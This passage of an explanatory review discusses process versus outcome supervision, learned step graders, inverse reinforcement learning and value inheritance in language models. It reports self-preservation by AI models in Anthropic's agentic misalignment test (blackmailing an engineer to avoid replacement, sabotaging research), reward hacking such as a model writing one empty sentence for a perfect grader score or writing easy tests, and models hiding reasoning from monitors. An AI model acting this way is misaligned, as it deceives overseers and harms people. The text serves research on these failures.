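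Uesato and colleagues trained one model on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as process supervision because the model sees every step. They also trained reward models to score solutions after each step. Outcome-trained reward models predict whether the final answer will be right, and process-trained ones predict whether the steps so far are right. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

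| Training | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

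Supervising the steps made little difference to the answers but greatly affected the reasoning. The second error rate is a rough estimate because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The gap between the last two rows is therefore too small to be meaningful.

Surprisingly, the scores from outcome-trained reward models matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the outcome labels used in training. This may be because it is easier to spot a wrong sum already on the page than to predict whether the solver will make a mistake later.

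OpenAI researchers got a clearer result on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition maths problems. Choosing from a large number of solutions to each problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked one with the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on outcomes. However, the researchers used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. They did not train a model to raise its score from either one, which would be a much harder test.

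### Why developers went back to results

DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learned mainly from rewards that a program could compute, such as whether a maths answer matched the known one or whether code passed its tests. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), R1's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of their cost and the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. Many developers have since taken the same approach.

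As of November 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* credits these checkable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Training for written proofs, open-ended answers and most of the good behavior developers want from a model still depends on learned rewards, which the paper describes as fragile.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Under Attack* how badly a learned step grader can fail. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, using only the grader's score as the reward. With Skywork, an open grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, they rephrased the model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain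 had come from style.

A second grading model, from the Qwen family, scored each solution by its worst step. The model being trained learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned a perfect score, and accuracy fell to zero.

The test was severe because the model could solve hardly any of the problems at first, so training had few good solutions to reinforce, and because nothing checked the final answer. Still, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and didn't try to trick the graders. One likely cause is the graders' training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that graders often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because most of the steps they learn from are labelled correct.

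General-purpose language models have similar weaknesses when they act as judges. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested seven models trained to keep thinking during a conversation. A judge model preferred their output, but for six of the seven, most of that preference disappeared when the researchers removed the visible thoughts and left only what a user would hear. An independent judge preferred the alternative in all seven cases. The first judge had largely been rewarding the appearance of careful thought. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models do poorly when they work alone to find defects in long reasoning traces. A panel of open models did significantly better, for 8% to 16% of the cost.

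Learned graders sometimes work better than exact checking. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained with a grader that wrote out its reasons before scoring each step averaged 41.1% accuracy on three maths tests, compared with 38% for a model trained with rewards based on the known answers. With the same kind of grader but no written reasons, the average was 34%. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends limiting step rewards or combining them with a check on the result, and testing a grader by how well the model trained with it performs. That seems sensible, since the graders that failed when used in training had looked much better on fixed sets of solutions.

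### Do results contain enough information?

A separate question is whether outcome supervision needs far more data even when every grade is accurate. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it often doesn't. In their setting, each step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each recorded attempt. It looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose totals fit the recorded ones, then uses $\hat r$ to grade steps. For any policy $\pi$, the gap between its estimated and true average reward is at most roughly

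$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts. That is a large increase, but the growth is polynomial, which is far slower than exponential.

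The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose the recorded attempts turned left or right at random at ten junctions, and $\pi$ always turns left. If a situation is just the number of the junction, $\pi$ makes each left turn twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so $C$ is 2. The full route of ten left turns appears on average once in 1,024 recorded attempts, so the ratio for whole routes is 1,024. Earlier analyses suggested that outcome supervision would depend on the ratio for whole routes, and the theorem replaces it with $C$.

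For a language model, however, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that start differently never reach the same situation again. By the tenth choice, $C$ is also 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage become essentially the same when a model works token by token. The theorem still holds, but $C$ can grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

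Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a lower bound for cases like this. Later steps blur the effect of earlier ones, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. If a share $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step, then judging a step that is $k$ steps from the end requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^2}$$

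results, where $\Delta^2$ is the size of the difference at the start and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then $\eta$ is $(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2$, or 0.81. Judging a step 20 steps from the end takes about 68 times as many results as judging the last one, and at 50 steps it takes about 38,000 times as many.

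The formula also determines how far from the end a learner can judge steps with a fixed amount of data. With a million results and $\Delta^2$ of 0.1, the limit is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7. Running many attempts from the same point helps only to a limited extent, because their results tend to be correlated. If the correlation between any two results is 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts gives only as much information as ten independent ones. Checking some intermediate steps works better, since each check shortens the distance to the next piece of feedback.

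The two proofs are compatible. Emadi points out that coverage grows exponentially in this setting, which puts it outside the range where the earlier theorem is useful. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar split for learners that collect their own data: the two kinds of supervision are almost equivalent when coverage is limited, but outcome supervision needs exponentially more data on some other problems. In practice the gap may be modest. Under its own assumptions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) predicts that a grader for 20-step solutions needs about 6.7 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, and it measures a ratio of 4.8 on competition maths.

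Emadi's bound also assumes that results are the learner's only evidence about whether a step is right. A pretrained language model has other evidence, because it can often find a mistake by reading the step itself.

### Learning to check steps from results

A model that already knows some mathematics can learn to check steps without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem and a finished solution. The models wrote out their thoughts, marked each step as right or wrong, then judged the final answer. The reward depended only on whether that last judgment was correct.

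In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to a huge power is 1 because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1. A model that notices the solution has confused the base with the exponent can tell that the answer is wrong, so rewarding correct verdicts also tends to reward careful checking.

After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. An older Qwen model trained on the step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5, but the comparison is uneven because it started from a different base model.

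Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for this to work. The information that the model's thoughts contain about the steps is at least

$$H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

measured in bits. The first term is how uncertain the verdict $D$ is before the model starts thinking, given its first reading $R$ of the solution. The second depends on how often the final verdict is wrong. The third is how uncertain the result would remain if someone supplied the correct label $Y$ for every step. If the model starts at 50:50, ends up wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the thoughts contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps. If the labels leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

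In maths, the steps nearly determine whether the answer is right. The link is much weaker in tasks such as using websites and other tools, where an agent can make a poor choice and still succeed. The gains were smaller on these tasks, as the formula suggests, with the same Qwen model improving from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first mistake. These tests also measure only how well the model finds errors in existing work, not whether it would stay reliable as a grader while another model was trained to get high grades from it.

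### Steps that a program can check

Some intermediate steps have their own checkable answers, so a developer can reward them without a learned grader. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They first fine-tuned two language models to analyse positions in a fixed format, listing what each candidate move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program could then extract each claim and check it against the rules or the Stockfish engine's analysis.

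| Model and training | Best move found | Final move agrees with its own analysis | Average error in win chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.310 |
| With rewards for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.452 |
| With rewards for the move and the steps | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.346 |
| With rewards for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.732 |
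| With rewards for the move and the steps | 54.5% | 98.5% | 0.286 |

Rewarding only the move made the models much better at chess but made their explanations much worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model ended up playing a move that its own analysis didn't rank highest. Rewarding the steps as well fixed the explanations but hardly changed how well the models played.

A smaller model showed the same pattern on GSM8K. Rewarding the steps as well as the answer raised accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.3%, but it raised the share of correct sums in the model's working from 65.8% to 90.5%. Improvement was expected, because the step rewards targeted these measures. Also, even an accurate, consistent explanation may not be what led to the move.

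A right answer seems more likely to hide bad reasoning when it is easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers very rarely had bad reasoning behind them in competition maths, and attributes this to the large number of possible answers. A chess position in these tests had only 27 legal moves on average. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models trained on final answers learn to guess an answer and then verify it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. Guessing isn't always a fault. Trying combinations until one makes 42 is a good way to solve the number puzzle, though it would be a poor way to explain a scientific result.

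In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that rewarding results favours shortcuts, much as copying a driver favoured the brake light. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Their conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. They also argue that step rewards block shortcuts because a shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps. This is plausible when a program checks the steps, but the model that scored well on Skywork's grader produced steps that only looked valid.

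Even exact step rewards can go wrong if they reward the wrong quantity. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the proportion of its steps that matched a reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.8% when only the answer counted. The abstract also reports better reasoning, but on the 45 questions they checked for this, only 22% of the traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for outcome rewards and 56% for the untrained model. The traces had become long and repetitive. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight raised validity to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The sample is small, but Emadi explains why this problem might arise. A solution with 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right scores 99 out of 100 on average, but has only a 37% chance of being entirely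 right.

### Punishing a wrong turn

A search includes steps that turn out to be useless, and a grader can mistake them for errors. Suppose a model working on the 42 puzzle starts with the dead end 3 × 4 = 12, goes back, and finds 10 × 4 and 5 − 3. All the arithmetic is correct. But Uesato and colleagues told their raters to look for the first major mistake, which they defined to include any step the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Under that rule, 3 × 4 is a mistake and every later step counts as incorrect, including the ones that solve the puzzle. A grader that scores a solution by its worst step would also mark down the whole solution for the dead end. Such grades reward a model for not exploring, or at least for not writing its exploration down.

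Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) may have encountered this problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to split each answer into claims and check them, and rewarded the answer only if every claim was correct. Applying the same check to the chain of thought improved results on a test where the model being trained had to rely on a supplied document, but worsened them on a test of open questions. They suggest that the checking model treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims, though they didn't test this. In the end, they let the model reason freely and then graded a short summary of its reasoning.

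Another solution is to grade a step by how much it changes the chance of success, which researchers call its advantage. Say the model solves the puzzle 60% of the time from the start. After it writes 3 × 4, the chance drops to 50%, so that step scores −10. Going back restores the chance to 60%, for +10. Writing 10 × 4 raises it to 90%, for +30, and finishing the puzzle adds the last 10. The total is +40, the same as the model would have scored without the detour. Jia and colleagues prove that training on advantages leads to the same best policy as training on the true reward. They also prove that using the chance of success itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy. A model might then collect reward for staying in a promising position without finishing.

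To estimate these chances, a developer can have the model continue many times from each step and count the successes, which takes a lot of computation. The method also measures progress toward the correct answer rather than whether each step is true. In the coat problem, "20% of £24 is £6" is false, but it would score well because it leads straight to the correct answer.

### The case for approving steps

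The safety argument for process supervision applies even if supervising the steps doesn't produce better answers. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should build AI systems from steps that people can understand and judge. Many important results, such as the effects of a policy, arrive too late to train on. A powerful system that learns only from results may also learn to score well using methods that nobody wanted or understands.

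This already happens on a small scale with agents. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites tests where a check on the final state passed agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing. In its own experiments, a judge shown only the request and the reply missed problems that the same model could detect when told to check each step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step earns credit for later rewards, even if nobody can see why it helped. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it is likely to be. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests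 that were easy to pass. MONA did not, because easy tests earned no approval and the later reward didn't count towards the step of writing them.

One objection to rewarding steps is that people may not recognise a good one. The first step of the windmill solution, for example, would look pointless to a judge who didn't know the rest. Emadi similarly observes that a step in a proof can look irregular but be valid in context. A system rewarded only for steps its overseer approves of will probably miss some strategies that work, and it can still be rewarded for bad steps that look good. Outcome supervision allows a system to find strategies that no one would have approved, which is the method's main advantage if the result is easy to check but its main danger otherwise.

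Grading a model's thoughts may also teach it to leave out whatever lowers its grade, which would make its reasoning less informative to anyone watching for bad behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers need reliable ways to prevent those thoughts from affecting the reward.

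## Can a person's values be worked out from what they did?

A developer has to decide what counts as good before grading a model's work, and for many tasks nobody can write that down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a reward for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which earlier supplied a critic for training on expert answers, is instead used to find a reward that would explain what someone did.

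A recovered reward can be useful in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. The robot learned to crawl with a method that separated the goal from the movement, but an imitation method whose reward depended on how the original body moved failed completely. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

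### Three people who choose alike

Researchers usually model people as noisy choosers, who tend to pick what they value but don't always manage it:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta R(a))$$

$R(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ is how reliably they act on that value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always pick the best option. The probability that they choose $a$ is $\exp(\beta R(a))$ divided by the sum of this quantity over all the available options.

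With two options, the odds of choosing B over A are $\exp(\beta\,(R(B) - R(A)))$. Someone who picks B 73% of the time has odds of 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7, so $\beta$ times the difference in value is 1. Very different people fit that description:

| Chooser | β | R(B) − R(A) | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild preference for B | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Careless, with a strong preference for B | 0.1 | 10 | 73% |
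| Perverse, with a mild preference for A | −1 | −1 | 73% |

Watching more choices between A and B would give a better estimate of the 73%, but it wouldn't distinguish the careful, careless and perverse choosers. An assistant should treat them differently, because the careless chooser would pay far more than the careful one to be sure of getting B, and the perverse one would be better off with A.

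A good fit isn't evidence for the noisy-chooser model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person has some chance of taking every action, there is always a reward that makes their behaviour fit the model's formula, but it may not be the person's own.

Sequences of actions add another ambiguity. Someone who takes the number 10 bus every morning may enjoy the ride or may want to get to the office. An observer can shift value from the office to the ride and still predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that such a shift is always possible, even when the observer knows exactly how noisy the person's choices are. The mistake matters if the route changes and no longer serves the office, because the observer will then wrongly predict that a commuter who only wants to get to work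 will stay on the number 10.

More observation helps with this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can determine a person's reward, apart from a constant, by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions.

### Separating wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both $R$ and $p$ from it.

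Any reward is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. An existing theorem then implies that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some possible reward would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Most of us would say that this person values their health and gives in to a craving. Here are some other accounts that fit the behaviour equally well:

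- The smoker wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. The reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs $\pi$ regardless.
- The smoker wants exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every alternative has 0, and the planner picks the highest.
- The smoker wants to avoid everything they do. Each action they take has a reward of −1, every alternative has 0, and the planner picks the lowest.
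- The ordinary account is right except for its sign. The smoker values bad health, and a planner with all the usual biases pursues the opposite of what they value.

The first three look like cheating, but Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule them out. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any program that does so can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines then turn the policy into one of the first three accounts, so those accounts are at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the ordinary account.

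The ordinary account is probably longer than the first three because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each effect. This step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a sensible account. The theorem also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right account is a single character. But in any reasonable language, the fourth account is nearly as simple as the ordinary one. It is also the most worrying, because a system that adopted it would try to make the smoker ill.

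Observing more behaviour can't show which of the four accounts is right, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The accounts predict the same actions in all of these situations, including on a rerouted bus.

Knowing something about how a person decided could help reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both of these opposite goals. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it called when the estimated chance of winning was high or low. This works only if the code's variables mean what their names suggest,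 and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

### Options the observer got wrong

Even with a sensible planner, an observer has to know what else the person could have chosen. Suppose an observer thinks a colleague is equally likely to prefer tea by 2 units or coffee by 2 units, with $\beta$ at 1. A tea-lover would choose tea 88% of the time and a coffee-lover 12% of the time, so seeing the colleague choose tea once raises the probability of a tea-lover from 50% to 88%. If the coffee had run out, both would have chosen tea, and the probability should stay at 50%. After five such mornings, an observer who doesn't know the coffee had run out will be more than 99.99% sure that the colleague prefers tea, even though the colleague may prefer coffee.

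Economists have the same problem with purchase data. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that they often can't observe which products a buyer considered, so they can't infer preferences from choices in the usual way. In the extreme case, according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the available options determine the choice completely and the data contain no information about preferences. A change in attention can also look like a change in taste. In an experiment reported in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), researchers varied how hard it was to consider the options, and the results were consistent with people's preferences staying the same while the options they considered changed.

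Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts because of its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for less.

They tested such errors in simulation, with a demonstrator who picked the best available route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot was wrong about which routes were available, and the researchers measured how much reward was lost compared with knowing the right ones. When the demonstrator and the robot both had the best route on their lists, the average loss was close to zero. When only the robot's list had it, the average loss was 0.23 if that list also contained all the demonstrator's routes, and 2.06 if it was missing some of them, with a worst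 case of 24.7.

The worst cases arose when the demonstrator had only bad routes and chose the least bad. If the robot's list left out a worse route, the chosen one looked like the worst available. The robot then inferred that the demonstrator liked walking a long way through lava, when the demonstrator actually disliked it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options. That makes the worst error less likely, but it would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly included a packet the shopper never noticed. A record of what the person considered and rejected would help in both cases.

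Rejected options are also the only evidence of how someone ranks everything below their favourite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know about a person is that they learn to choose well over time, we can infer only their preferred action in each situation. We can learn more only if the person sometimes makes inferior choices, and makes the worse ones less often.

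### Modelling temptation and short-sightedness

One way to separate wants from mistakes is to describe the mistakes in advance. Evans and colleagues model people who may have false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version, the value of a reward $d$ days away is divided by $1 + d$. If the choice is between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow, the values are 100 and 55, so the person takes the \$100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the values are 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the \$110 but takes the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

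In one example, someone walks to lunch three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, they take a longer route that avoids passing the doughnut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A model that does account for it assigns a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in.

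Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% said the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this isn't clear evidence that most people agree with the model's inference. The method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, but it can only identify biases from a list that the researchers supply. It also assumes that what the walker wants from a distance is the real preference and that the craving is the error, which seems reasonable for smoking but more debatable for doughnuts.

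*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with limited foresight. It models a person as someone who searches a limited number of steps ahead, acts on the best partial plan they find, and then plans again. In one of the paper's puzzles, a player must use keys to unlock doors and reach one of three gems. If the player spends a key on the nearest door and gets stuck, the model can still infer which gem they were after.

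The bounded planner also makes better use of backtracking. In one recording, the player picks up a key, walks on, then turns back for a second key needed only for the blue gem. The noisy-chooser model continues to rate the yellow gem as more likely because it treats turning back as a plausible slip. Across ten recordings, the bounded planner's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the noisy chooser. This is a small test, and agreement with human judges shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs. The researchers also tested the planner on recordings of five people solving puzzles. Three-quarters of the way through, its first guess was right 79% of the time in a puzzle with three possible gems and 73% of the time in one with five possible words.

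The observer must already know the rules of the puzzle and have a complete list of possible goals. Wanting to get stuck isn't on the list, which rules out perverse explanations of the person's behavior from the start.

### How long the choice took

A log of choices could easily include how long each one took. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model in which evidence for each option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold $a$. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in value, $r$, is larger. The chance of choosing B and the average time are

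$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ar}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

The first formula is the same as the noisy chooser's, with $\beta = 2a$. The careful chooser, with $a = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, takes 0.23 units of time on average. The careless one, with $a = 0.05$ and $r = 10$, takes 0.0023 units. The careless chooser is 100 times as fast, so the two are easy to tell apart by their times.

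Response times can't distinguish the careful chooser from a perverse one who weighs the options just as slowly and then names the one they like less. The model excludes the perverse chooser by assuming that the threshold is positive. It also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If one person's values, threshold and noise were all ten times another's, their choices and response times would be identical.

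Response times are most useful for strong preferences. Once someone almost always picks B, further choices reveal little about how much they prefer it, but the choices still get faster as the preference gets stronger. For a simple class of rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, and that adding response times avoids this.

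Real response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how complicated the question is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers, and uses only their order. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched one that used choices alone with 61% to 83% of the data. Comparing only within groups is a sensible precaution, but it gives up the comparison between people that distinguished the careful chooser from the careless one.

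### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they chose something is more direct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is always red in the training comparisons, the learned reward can rely on colour instead of size, much as the cloned driver relied on the brake light.

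One method attaches a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison between two robot movements. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space. The method then trains the reward model to predict the preference using only the part of each movement's representation along that direction, and pushes the remaining parts of the two representations toward equal scores.

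When the researchers swapped the colours, a reward model trained without reasons ranked 54% of the pick-up comparisons correctly, and one trained with reasons ranked 82% correctly. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true. The shoppers who chose stockings by position and then gave other explanations would have misled the reward model.

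People also leave things out when they teach, because they can attend to only a few features at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features the person's teaching left unclear, asks about those, and explains what each question is meant to settle. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the recovered reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The person has less to remember, though the robot still needs a list of features that might matter.

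### Choosing the assumptions openly

All of these methods rely on assumptions that the behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they include a judgement about what counts as a mistake. They point out that people routinely infer what others want and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. They recommend looking for the smallest sufficient set and stating it. For instance, assuming that $\beta$ is positive removes the perverse chooser from the table.

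Economists have long done something similar by fixing the value of one option. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they want to know what happens next. Stating the assumption lets other people dispute it. If it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even if the model fits the readers' behaviour perfectly.

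### Values that were never settled

People may not have fixed values to recover in the first place. If the digits of a social security number can change what someone will pay for chocolate, it isn't clear that the person had a price in mind beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite experiments in which people changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and surveys in which question order changed the answers.

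Forced choices can hide that a person finds two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data used to train AI systems generally don't let people say so. Someone torn between careers in law and music might pick each half the time. Under the noisy-chooser formula, the two careers then have equal value, so a small rise in a lawyer's salary should make the person favor law. A person who can't compare the careers may stay just as torn, and an observer will mistake this for poor reasoning.

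*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this view, choices are evidence of those values, norms and reasons, and a system shouldn't make satisfying the choices its goal. This seems right for choosing a career but matters less for choosing a tea, where most people's tastes are stable enough to predict. It also makes learning from choices harder, because norms and reasons are even less likely than preferences to appear in a record of what people chose.

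*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form some preferences while interacting with a system, so the system helps to produce the evidence it learns from. An advertiser's program might show someone manipulative adverts, record that they bought the product and infer that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system uncertain about a person's reward can sometimes raise its expected score by changing the person's behaviour to fit a reward that is easier to satisfy.

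## Do models take up values better when they are taught the reasons?

We can't determine what a person values from behaviour alone, but language models learn from text that contains much more than behaviour. Value inheritance occurs when a model trained on what people wrote or did takes up the values that guided those people. This would help developers a lot, because a model that shared people's values could act well in situations that nobody thought to include in its training.

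On one view, training a model to copy good conduct settles what it does in familiar cases but not why it does it. A model that learns to refuse requests for help with burglary may have learned that theft harms people, or only that it should refuse messages about picking locks. In the second case, it would also refuse to help an apprentice locksmith. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes a similar criticism of safety training that uses labelled examples. The model has to infer the standard from the labels alone, which takes a lot of data and can leave the boundaries in the wrong places.

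The other side points out that human writing contains a lot of explanation. Novels describe their characters' motives and judges publish the reasons for their rulings, so a network has to learn a good deal about what people care about to predict such text well. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that current models can also act on this knowledge by following the spirit of a request, for example when a child asks where to find the farm their dog went to. The post calls giving a model human values tractable but not solved.

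Still, a model can know what people value without acting on it. To predict fiction well, it has to understand swindlers as well as their victims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If so, how the model behaves in situations that the later training didn't cover depends largely on which character it plays there.

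### What a model falls back on

Anthropic's agentic misalignment test puts a model in a situation of this kind. The model handles email for a fictional company, learns from the messages that the company is about to replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful. In one version, the model also learns that Kyle, who is due to carry out the shutdown, is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Models from several developers, including the Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed him.

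In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chat conversations, which taught it little about how to behave as an agent with tools. They think Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect of AIs in such stories. They concluded that the problem was mostly not that some part of training had encouraged blackmail by accident.

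In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than others. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the name was "Claude", so that character also needed improvement.

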